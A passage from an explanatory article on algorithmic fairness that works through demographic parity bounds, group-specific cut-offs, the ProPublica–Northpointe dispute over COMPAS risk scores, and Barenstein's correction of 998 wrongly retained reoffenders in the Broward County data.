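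The sum of two error rates is also not the same thing as overall accuracy. It counts both groups equally, however small one of them is. If one group made up 1 percent of the population and had all the errors, an error rate of 0.129 in that group would reduce overall accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a paper about data that have been scrambled to protect privacy, has a formula that does take group sizes into account. It applies to the most accurate classifiers possible for a given gap, if the share of people they flag overall must equal the overall base rate:

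error = 2w₀w₁ × (|p₀ − p₁| − gap)

where w₀ and w₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. For Zhao and colleagues' figures and a gap of zero, this is about 0.064. Even with perfect information, then, a tool with parity that flagged the right number of people would be wrong about 6.4 percent of them. With the same base rates but groups of 90 and 10 percent, it would be wrong about 2.3 percent.

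Requiring equalised odds as well makes the minimum much higher. If p is the overall base rate, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that any classifier with equalised odds satisfies

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap / |p₀ − p₁|)

When the gap is zero, the second factor is 1. The overall base rate in Zhao and colleagues' data is 0.467, so a tool with both equalised odds and parity would be wrong about at least 46.7 percent of defendants, which is the error rate of a tool that flags nobody. This formula doesn't apply to a tool that satisfies parity alone, which can be far more accurate.

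### A test on income data

Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.196 before rounding. They trained a neural network against an adversary that worked from the network's internal features, and gradually increased the penalty for revealing a person's sex. The third column below shows the minimum that their formula gives for each gap.

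| Strength of penalty | Gap | Minimum sum of error rates | Actual sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.007 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.164 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.168 | 0.360 |

Zhao and Gordon describe the results as consistent with the theory, as they must be, since no model could break the bound. But the bound is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. Between no penalty and a penalty of 5, the bound rose by 0.157, while the actual errors rose by only 0.020. Between 5 and 50, the gap hardly changed, but the errors rose by 0.065. Most of the network's loss of accuracy therefore came with almost no gain in parity, and the training method probably caused it.

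### Different cut-offs for different groups

We can calculate how much parity reduces an imperfect model's accuracy by looking at one person at a time. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that someone has a risk r of a positive label. Flagging them has a probability r of being right, and not flagging them has a probability 1 − r. The most accurate rule is therefore to flag everyone with a risk above 0.5. Reversing that rule's decision about one person lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2r − 1|, which is 0.4 for someone with a risk of 0.7 and 0.02 for someone with a risk of 0.51.

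Parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the tool is most accurate when it flags the riskiest people in each group. If one group has more high-risk people, flagging its riskiest 30 percent requires a higher cut-off than flagging the riskiest 30 percent of the other group. So the most accurate rule under parity has a separate cut-off for each group.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for a more general goal. They considered a court that wants to prevent violent crime but also to avoid detaining people, and that weighs each detention as a fraction c of a crime prevented. The court's best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c or, if it must satisfy parity, everyone above a cut-off that depends on their group. Maximizing accuracy is the special case in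 which c is one half. The theorem assumes that risk scores are spread smoothly from 0 to 1, so that no two people are tied. Where there are ties, as there always are on a ten-point scale like that of COMPAS, the court may have to choose at random among people with the same score.

An invented example shows the costs. Each of these two groups has 100 people, and the tool's estimates of their risk are correct.

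| Group | People at risk 0.7 | People at risk 0.2 | Expected positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 35 |

The base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.35 in group B, a difference of 15 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the tool flags the 60 higher-risk people in group A and the 30 in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 30 points. On average, its predictions are correct for 42 of the 60 people it flags in group A and 32 of the 40 it doesn't. In group B, they are correct for 21 of the 30 it flags and 56 of the 70 it doesn't. The expected total is 151 correct predictions out of 200, or 75.5 percent.

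The tool can reach parity if it stops flagging 30 of group A's higher-risk people, which loses 0.4 correct predictions per person on average, or if it starts flagging 30 of group B's lower-risk people, which loses 0.6 per person.

| Rule | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Expected correct in A | Expected correct in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 74 | 77 | 75.5% |
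| Parity, flagging 30 fewer in A | 30 | 30 | 62 | 77 | 69.5% |
| Parity, flagging 30 more in B | 60 | 60 | 74 | 59 | 66.5% |

The first way lowers accuracy less, by six percentage points, and no mixture of the two does better. Zhao and Gordon's bound is too weak to show this loss. It only requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.15 under parity, but they were already 0.26 and 0.23 before parity was imposed, and they are 0.38 and 0.23 afterwards.

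In this example every step towards parity lowers accuracy by the same amount, because nobody has a risk near 0.5. With real scores the first steps usually lower it least, since the tool can begin by changing predictions for people whose risk is close to 0.5. That may be why the gap in the Adult experiment fell so far before the errors rose much. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, therefore ask how accurate a classifier can be at each level of fairness, which is more informative than asking only about exact parity. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy is lost by imposing parity on COMPAS predictions, because the loss depends on how many defendants have scores near the cut-off.

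### Why the gap can exceed the base-rate difference

The cut-off made the gap in selection rates between groups A and B twice the gap in their base rates. The share of people in the higher-risk category is 30 percentage points larger in group A. People in that category have a risk of 0.7, compared with 0.2 in the lower one, so group A's base rate is 15 points higher (0.5 × 30). The cut-off turns 0.7 into a yes and 0.2 into a no, so group A's selection rate is the full 30 points higher.

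An auditor therefore can't subtract the base-rate difference from the gap and treat the rest as bias. Half of the gap here would remain, even though the estimates are correct and the tool applies one cut-off to everybody. A gap can also exist when the base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 0.4, while half of another group has a risk of 0.7 and the other half 0.1. Both base rates are 0.4, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different spreads of risk.

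Their Broward County data show a similar pattern. They took 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's records and trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, leaving race out of the inputs. They chose the cut-off that would detain 30 percent of defendants, about the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. That cut-off would have detained 40 percent of the black defendants and 18 percent of the white ones, a gap of 0.22. In an analysis of the Broward data published a year later, the rates of arrest for violent offences were 21 percent for black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants, a gap of only 0.09.

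### Equal risk, unequal treatment

To reach parity with the least loss of accuracy in the example, the tool flags all 30 people in group B with a risk of 0.7, but only 30 of the 60 in group A with the same risk. If a flag means detention, those people in group B could reasonably complain that they would have had an even chance of release in group A. The 30 people flagged in group A could also complain, because the tool picked them at random from 60 people with the same risk. Without ties in the scores, the tool wouldn't need a random draw, but some people in group B could still complain that they would have been released in group A.

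If the designer must treat people with the same risk alike, whatever their group, the only way to reach parity in this example is to give everyone the same chance of being flagged. The most accurate way to do that is to flag nobody, which is correct for 57.5 percent of people. Parity with 69.5 percent accuracy is possible only if the tool uses group membership.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues see this as an argument for a single cut-off, because it holds everyone to the same standard. They add that a US court would probably apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding constitutional test, to a rule that set a separate cut-off for each race.

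They also estimated the effects of parity in Broward County if the total number of people detained stayed at 30 percent. About 17 percent of the detainees would be people whom the single cut-off would have released, and an equal number of riskier people would be released instead. Violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9 percent. The label covers two years, which is longer than most defendants wait for trial, so the 9 percent figure is better read as a measure of how much parity worsens the choice of whom to detain than as a forecast of crime before trial.

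### Can parity harm every group?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that parity can harm even the group that the tool flags more often. Helping that group might otherwise have justified the loss of accuracy.

The argument starts with the benefits and harms of detention. Detaining someone with a risk r prevents r violent crimes on average. If preventing a crime has a benefit b and detaining someone does harm d, detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least d, that is, when r is at least d/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should therefore use a cut-off of 25 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on group membership, so 25 percent is the right cut-off for each group considered on its own.

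On their estimates from the Broward data, the best way to reach parity is a cut-off of 31 percent for black defendants and 16 percent for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but that contradicts its own statement that white defendants would face the stricter rule. There is a way to check. At the best pair of cut-offs, detaining slightly more of both groups should neither help nor hurt, so the people at the two cut-offs must have an average risk of 25 percent. Black defendants are about 60 percent of the total, and 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × 16 is 25. The printed order gives 22.)

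Both cut-offs are now wrong. The court detains a white defendant with a risk of 20 percent, although the detention does more harm than the crime it is likely to prevent. It releases a black defendant with a risk of 28 percent, although detaining him would have better protected the people he might harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims of violent crime usually know the offender and that most such crime is between people of the same race. So most of the harm from each cut-off falls on the community of the defendants it applies to, black communities for the lenient one and white communities for the strict one.

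This shows that both communities lose in total, but not that everyone in them loses. The black defendant with a risk of 28 percent is better off at home than in jail. We can conclude that his community is worse off only if we weigh his freedom against his neighbours' safety and accept that one crime is as bad as four detentions. Someone who thinks that jailing a person who would have done nothing wrong is much worse than this weighting implies would choose a higher cut-off for everybody. Parity would still usually push one group's cut-off above that level and the other's below it.

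The argument is stronger in medicine, where the same person bears the harms and gets the benefits. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using a national survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have the disease. Earlier researchers had suggested a blood test for anyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent. That rule would screen 81 percent of the Asian Americans and 69 percent of the white Americans, a gap of 12 points, although the base rates differ by only about 2.

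To screen 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. An Asian patient with a risk of 2 percent would miss a worthwhile test, and a white patient with a risk of 1.2 percent would have one that wasn't worthwhile. Neither group would gain on average, and because there is no shortage of tests, turning away one patient doesn't help another.

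The expanded paper also proves that this conflict is the normal case. If the best cut-off lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of risk distributions the groups could have, no rule that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, but roughly, parity would require two smooth curves to have exactly the same area beyond the cut-off, which would be a coincidence. The harm may still be small, because if the areas were nearly the same, parity would require only a slight change in the cut-offs.

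### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the harms and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone with the same risk, and often they are not. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors mention a defendant who is the only carer for her children, and acknowledge that detaining black defendants might do more social damage than detaining white ones. If it did, the best cut-off for black defendants would be higher, and a rule with two cut-offs might be the most efficient. That rule would produce parity only by accident, because the difference between the cut-offs would depend on the damage, not on the selection rates.

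It also treats each decision as independent of the others. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the assumptions usually made when decisions are judged by their total utility, and give the example that refusing one family member a loan can make it harder for another to repay theirs. They also note that people may change their behaviour in response to the rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a model of hiring in which separate cut-offs encourage an under-represented group to invest in training, until employers no longer need separate cut-offs. They also accept that a university may want a diverse class and not simply the best individual applicants. These are good reasons to doubt that a single cut-off is always best, especially for loans, jobs and university places, though they have less force for a blood test.

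The risk estimates must also properly use the available information about both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups 20 percent of defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. He uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and assigns them all the average risk of 20 percent. His scores are calibrated in both groups and he applies one cut-off to everyone, but he detains only black defendants. The demographic parity gap would give an auditor a reason to ask how he made the scores, but the gap alone couldn't show whether he had ignored evidence or white defendants' risks really were so similar.

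The most doubtful assumption for COMPAS is that the labels are right. The records show arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest a black offender than a white one for the same conduct. If this made the estimated risk of black defendants six points too high near the cut-off, an estimate of 31 percent would mean a true risk of 25 percent, and the lenient cut-off that parity required for them would be exactly right. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They defend their own analysis by using only violent offences, for which the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches victims' reports. They accept that arrests for drug offences are biased against black people, so their case against parity is weaker for the general file, which includes new drug arrests.

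## Court records: the gap in the COMPAS scores

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that COMPAS was biased against black people, citing a difference in error rates. They did not report a demographic parity gap, but anyone can calculate one from the counts that ProPublica published with the story.

The counts cover the 7,214 people in the general file. Broward County scored them before trial in 2013 or 2014, and ProPublica followed their records for two years. Of these people, 3,696 were black and 2,454 were white. In the table, "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, and "reoffended" means a new recorded offence within two years.

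| Defendants | Higher risk, reoffended | Higher risk, did not reoffend | Low risk, reoffended | Low risk, did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |
| White | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |

These counts give the following rates, with differences in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Rate | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
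| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffended | 35.0% | 28.8% | 6.1 |

The demographic parity gap is 24 points, twice the base-rate difference. If COMPAS had satisfied equalised odds, the gap could not have been more than 12 points, so the error rates had to differ between the groups. ProPublica complained about this difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. Overall accuracy was much closer, at 64 percent for black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

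### Dividing up the gap

A group's selection rate depends only on its base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, so we can start with the white defendants' figures and replace them one at a time with the black defendants'.

| Figures used | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| All three from white defendants | 34.8% |
| Base rate from black defendants | 38.3% |
| True positive rate from black defendants as well | 48.4% |
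| All three from black defendants | 58.8% |

Changing only the base rate accounts for about 3 of the 24 points. The differences in true positive rates and false positive rates account for about 10 points each. The exact split depends on the order of the changes. The base rate accounts for 3.5 points if it changes first, 3.3 if it changes last, 5.9 if it changes second, after the true positive rate, and 0.9 if it changes second, after the false positive rate. In every order, the true and false positive rates together account for most of the gap.

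ProPublica's counts for the violent scores show the same pattern more strongly. COMPAS rated 41 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants as higher risk for violence, a gap of 21 points, but the base rates were only 14 and 9 percent. The difference in base rates alone accounts for less than one point of the gap.

A tool with no bias can produce the pattern in the general file, so we can't conclude that base rates explain 3 points of the gap and bias explains the other 20 or so. In the previous section's invented example of groups A and B, the tool estimated every risk correctly and applied the same cut-off to everybody, yet its error rates differed between the groups.

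| Group | Selection rate | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 84% | 36% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 60% | 14% |

If group B had group A's base rate but kept its own error rates, the gap would shrink by only 7 of its 30 points. The remaining 23 come from the groups' different error rates.

This happens because error rates depend on the people being scored as well as the tool. A false positive is someone above the cut-off who does not reoffend, and group A has twice as many people above the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Discrimination, in the usual legal and economic sense, depends on whether people at the margin of a decision face the same standard, but error rates are averages that include people far from the margin. A higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower cut-off,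 which would be discrimination, or only that more of its members are high-risk.

When Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data to estimate each defendant's risk of a violent arrest, the distributions for black and white defendants had clearly different shapes. A single cut-off applied to these estimates would therefore also produce unequal error rates. Error rates like ProPublica's would appear whether or not COMPAS was biased, so they can't show whether it is.

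### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and introduced a technical report by three of the company's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. The company objected that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different base rates. It thought the scores should be judged by how often people with a given rating reoffend, and by that standard COMPAS treats the races nearly alike. Among those rated as higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

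Northpointe called ProPublica's error rates "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency" because a judge can see a defendant's score but cannot know who will reoffend. A rate calculated only among people who do not go on to reoffend therefore doesn't help the judge interpret a score. This is a fair point about using scores, but a defendant who would not reoffend may still want to know the chance of being rated higher risk, which that rate measures.

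The two sides divided the same numbers by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated as higher risk make up 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37 percent of the black defendants with a higher-risk rating. For the 349 white defendants wrongly rated as higher risk, the figures are 23 and 41 percent. So black defendants fare much worse on the first measure and slightly better on the second.

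ProPublica mixed up the two in its rejoinder, which gave 45 and 23 percent as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a related mistake. It compares *likelihood ratios*, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which are 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating raises the odds of reoffending. A higher-risk rating raises the odds more for white defendants, but their odds are lower to begin with.

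Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) tried to explain the dispute to a general audience in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Using a slightly smaller set of defendants, they confirmed that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Of those with a score of 7, for example, 60 percent of the white defendants and 61 percent of the black defendants reoffended. They pointed out that if people in the same risk category reoffend equally often whatever their race, and one race reoffends more overall, the tool must put a larger share of that race in the higher category. Both the demographic parity gap and the unequal false positive rates follow from this.

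Among black and white defendants combined in ProPublica's data, 62 percent of those rated higher risk reoffended, compared with 32 percent of those rated low risk. If both rates had been the same for each race, a group with one percentage point more of its members rated higher risk would have had a base rate only 0.3 points higher. The 12-point difference in base rates would therefore have required a demographic parity gap of about 40 points, with COMPAS rating about 65 percent of black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants as higher risk.

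The real gap is smaller because the two figures differed slightly by race. Among defendants with a low rating, 35 percent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, so those in the "low" category had lower scores on average, and we would expect fewer of them to reoffend. Concluding from the difference that COMPAS was too lenient towards black defendants would repeat the earlier mistake in the other direction.

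### Nobody asked for parity

Neither Northpointe nor ProPublica proposed demographic parity as the test. Northpointe expected more black defendants to get higher ratings, given their higher rate of arrest. ProPublica replied that this was "true, but not the whole story". It objected that COMPAS had overpredicted reoffending among black defendants and underpredicted it among white defendants. COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with the 51 percent who reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants, compared with the 39 percent who did.

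That comparison gives another way to divide the gap. The base-rate difference accounts for 12 points, rating too many black defendants as higher risk accounts for about 7, and rating too few white defendants as higher risk accounts for about 5. This division has the same weakness as the first, since even the unbiased tool in the invented example flags 60 percent of a group with a base rate of 50 percent.

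Some critics of ProPublica wrote as if it had asked for equal scores. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, accused it of treating a racial difference in average scores as proof of a biased test, which they said "is not true—not true at all". They are right that such a difference does not prove bias. But ProPublica had published the score distributions with a warning that these did not account for other factors, and it also looked at error rates and at defendants with similar records.

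Equal error rates, which ProPublica demanded, would have brought COMPAS close to parity. If black defendants had had the same true and false positive rates as white defendants, the gap would have been about 3 points, all of it due to the difference in base rates. A more accurate tool with equal error rates would have had a larger gap, up to 12 points. Northpointe's standard, if it covers both risk categories and holds exactly, requires a gap of about 40 points. So although nobody argued about selection rates, the two standards implied very different ones.

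Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors sided mostly with Northpointe, because they thought a score of 7 should mean the same thing for everybody. But they thought ProPublica's findings still mattered. If mistakes fall more heavily on black defendants whatever the tool, a court can make them less harmful. The researchers suggested replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring, so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily.

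### Other cut-offs

Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, arguing that counting medium scores as higher risk had inflated the false positive rate. Flores and colleagues published counts at both possible cut-offs for the 5,278 black and white defendants who remained after ProPublica's stricter filter.

| Cut-off | Defendants | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of flagged people who reoffended |
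|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | Black | 58% | 72% | 42% | 65% |
| 5 and above | White | 33% | 50% | 22% | 59% |
| 8 and above | Black | 27% | 38% | 14% | 75% |
| 8 and above | White | 11% | 20% | 5% | 73% |

Raising the cut-off reduces the gap from about 25 points to 16, but moves the ratio of the selection rates further from parity, from 0.57 to 0.40. The false positive rates follow the same pattern. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that the disparity was starker at the higher cut-off, with black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. This is true of the ratio, but the difference between the rates fell by about half. ProPublica's cut-off of 5 produces almost the largest gap possible, since no cut-off could produce a gap above 24.5 points in the data that Chouldechova used.

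Chouldechova plotted the results at every cut-off. At the lowest, the tool flags everybody, so the share of flagged people who reoffend in each group equals that group's base rate. The difference between the groups shrinks as the cut-off rises, and Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at cut-offs of 5 and above. But the error rates remain unequal across the range of cut-offs, as they must wherever predictive parity holds and base rates differ.

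She also doubted that a cut-off of 8 would suit the courts. In published estimates, missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, and in the table above the cut-off of 8 misses 62 percent of black reoffenders and 80 percent of white ones.

Her last plot shows what it would take to satisfy part of each side's demand. Suppose a court wanted a tool that gave black defendants the white defendants' false positive rate of 23 percent, and whose flags were correct 59 percent of the time in each group. The tool would have to miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders, where COMPAS missed 28 percent. It would flag only about 28 percent of black defendants, compared with the 35 percent of white defendants COMPAS flagged, so the gap would change direction.

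Two recent papers suggest that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity only roughly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a rule with 66 percent accuracy under which 66 percent of the flagged white defendants and 68 percent of the flagged black defendants reoffended. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) used the cut-off of 5 again and tested subgroups of black defendants against white defendants. Several subgroups passed, and those that failed were mainly groups of younger black men, who reoffended more often after a higher-risk rating than white defendants did. This difference doesn't support ProPublica's charge, because it means the rating was right more often for those men.

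### Defendants with similar records

To find out whether race itself made a difference, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the odds of a higher score from several factors at once. It reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and whether they later reoffended.

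The 45 percent figure holds only for some defendants. It matches the model's result for a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not go on to reoffend. Under the model, his chance of a higher score is 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is black. If a white defendant's chance is 50 percent, an otherwise identical black defendant's chance is 62 percent, an increase of less than a quarter.

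Flores and colleagues thought this analysis was backwards because it uses later offences to predict an earlier score. They predicted arrests from scores instead. Allowing for age and sex, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest that white defendants had. When they added the score, the ratio fell to 1.09, which was not statistically different from 1. So the score accounted for nearly all of the difference in arrests between the races.

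These results are compatible because ProPublica compared people with the same outcome and found different scores, while Flores and colleagues compared people with the same score and found similar outcomes. This is the same disagreement over denominators, with more variables. Like ProPublica, Chouldechova found a disparity among people who did not reoffend. Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher score before adjustment and 1.7 times after it. The disparity persisted among people with few prior offences who faced only misdemeanour charges.

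Whether the gap that remains after adjustment is bias depends on what the adjustment left out. ProPublica's file contains age, charges and prior offences, but COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, and the regressions can't separate the effect of race from the effects of answers missing from the file. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses three methods designed to isolate the causal effect of race, and estimates the racial bias in the data at between 12 and 19 percent. Agreement among the three methods makes it less likely that the choice of method produced the result, but does less to rule out a factor missing from the data, because its absence would affect all three.

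### What the records leave out

The Broward records are good enough to reveal when scores are badly calibrated against later arrests, and they show that COMPAS scores are badly calibrated by sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who took the scores at face value would detain some women who were less dangerous than men the court released.

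Some judges apparently know this and discount women's scores, though the evidence is anecdotal. The selection rates in this section do not capture such adjustments because they count ratings, not decisions. People with scores of 5 or more were more likely to be detained before trial, but ProPublica's tables do not show what judges would have done without the score. The racial gap in detention caused by COMPAS could be much smaller than 24 points if judges often ignored the score or would have detained the same people anyway.

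Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica answered that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial. That justifies studying the scores in that setting, but poor results might reflect the county's choice of tool as much as flaws in the tool itself.

The records also can't show who reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people labelled as not reoffending probably did. If the police catch offenders of one race more often, the true difference in base rates is larger or smaller than 12 points, and the false positive rates are wrong as well. Barenstein also found an error in how ProPublica assembled the file, which left too many reoffenders in it and so affects the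 base rates. The 24-point gap is calculated without the arrest records, but every attempt to say how much of it is justified relies on them.

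## Audits of the dataset: how many defendants reoffended

Researchers disagree about whether the labels in the COMPAS data are balanced, which anyone can check by counting one column. Zhao and colleagues call the dataset balanced in both label and race, as do Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*. But in *Exploring Equality*, Lee and Sayer (2025) trained a neural network with a weighted loss function, which makes mistakes on one label count more than mistakes on the other, because they thought the standard function ignored "COMPAS's label imbalance". They used the general file of 7,214 people but don't give the share with a positive label in the text.

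In the general file, 45.1 percent of defendants are labeled as having reoffended, so the labels are close to evenly split. The table gives the counts for the main versions of the data. The "filtered" versions leave out defendants whose original charge ProPublica could not find.

| Version | People | Positive labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General file | 7,214 | 3,251 | 45.1% |
| General file, filtered | 6,172 | 2,809 | 45.5% |
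| General file, black and white defendants | 6,150 | 2,867 | 46.6% |
| General file, black and white defendants, filtered | 5,278 | 2,483 | 47.0% |
| General file, Barenstein's correction | 6,216 | 2,253 | 36.2% |
| Violent offences, larger file | 6,454 | 736 | 11.4% |
| Violent offences, smaller file, filtered | 4,020 | 652 | 16.2% |

Most of these counts come from ProPublica and Barenstein. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) gives the 47 percent figure. Zhao and colleagues give 46.7 percent for 6,172 people, about one percentage point higher than ProPublica's rate for a set of the same size. They may have calculated it from only part of the data, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

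Negative labels outnumber positive ones by 1.22 to 1 in the general file. Researchers often weight a loss function in inverse proportion to how often each label occurs, which here would make a missed reoffender count 1.22 times as much as a false alarm. Lee and Sayer don't state their weights, but this method would have corrected only slightly for the imbalance.

A ratio of 1.22 to 1 is still an imbalance, and *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as one, but reports that COMPAS is the least imbalanced of the three datasets it covers. There is no agreed ratio at which imbalance becomes extreme, but other fairness datasets provide a comparison. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives label ratios for 13 of them, and the general COMPAS file is the third most even. The Adult dataset, which Zhao and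 colleagues do call imbalanced, has a ratio of about 3 to 1. The least even, a larger census dataset on income, has a ratio of 15 to 1. By that standard, it is wrong to call the general COMPAS file "extremely imbalanced".

### The 998 extra reoffenders

The 45.1 percent figure is too high. Barenstein, an economist, discovered this by plotting the number of people in the file by COMPAS screening date.

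Confirming that someone did not reoffend within two years requires two years of records. ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so a two-year file should exclude anyone screened after 1 April 2014. The county's data continue to the end of 2014. ProPublica should therefore have dropped everyone screened in the last nine months, but it dropped only those who had not reoffended. It kept anyone with two years of follow-up outside jail and prison, and also anyone who reoffended within two years, however short the follow-up.

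Such a rule leaves only reoffenders from those nine months, but someone could easily write it while trying to keep only defendants whose labels are known. Suppose two people were screened on the same day in October 2014. Police arrested one of them for a new offence that December, so his label is positive. The other had no new arrest by April 2016, but six months of his two years remained, so his label was still unknown. The rule keeps the first person and drops the second.

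Before ProPublica applied the rule, it had 10,331 people, of whom 3,473 had reoffended at some point and 6,858 had not. Afterwards it had 3,471 and 3,743. Almost every reoffender stayed, while 45 percent of the others left. (The 3,471 include 220 people who first reoffended after more than two years, and who therefore have a negative label.)

Barenstein removed 998 reoffenders whose screening came too late, which left 2,253 reoffenders among 6,216 people, or 36.2 percent. ProPublica had kept 44 percent more two-year reoffenders than it should have.

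Two checks support the correction. Among people in ProPublica's file from each quarter between January 2013 and March 2014, 35 to 38 percent reoffended. For the next three quarters the figure is 99 or 100 percent, plainly because of the rule. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis, which includes each person for as long as their records run and so needs no cut-off date. It gave a two-year reoffending rate of 46 percent for ProPublica's file, 37 percent for the corrected file and 34 percent for all 10,331 people.

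Judging by the last figure, 36.2 percent may still be slightly high. Barenstein attributes the difference to the people from late 2014, who are missing from the corrected file. Another possible cause is that ProPublica dropped non-reoffenders who had spent too much of the period in custody but didn't apply the same test to reoffenders. Barenstein tried an earlier cut-off, in January 2014, to make the two groups more comparable, and the rate barely changed, rising to 36.3 percent.

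Northpointe's researchers and Flores and colleagues both used ProPublica's data to dispute its conclusions, and neither group noticed the error. Barenstein thinks the error may matter little in practice, since the companies that build risk scores are unlikely to have made it too. It matters more for research, because a model that matches the average risk in the general file will overstate the corrected rate by about nine percentage points.

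### What the correction does to the gap

Barenstein published corrected counts for black and white defendants, from which we can recalculate the rates in the previous section.

| Rate | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 56.5% | 34.8% | 31.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 72.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
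| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffended | 35.0% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The false positive rates are identical because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of them. The true positive rates depend only on reoffenders, and they hardly change because COMPAS rated 62 percent of the 998 removed reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 63 percent of those who remained. ProPublica's main finding, the difference in error rates, therefore still holds.

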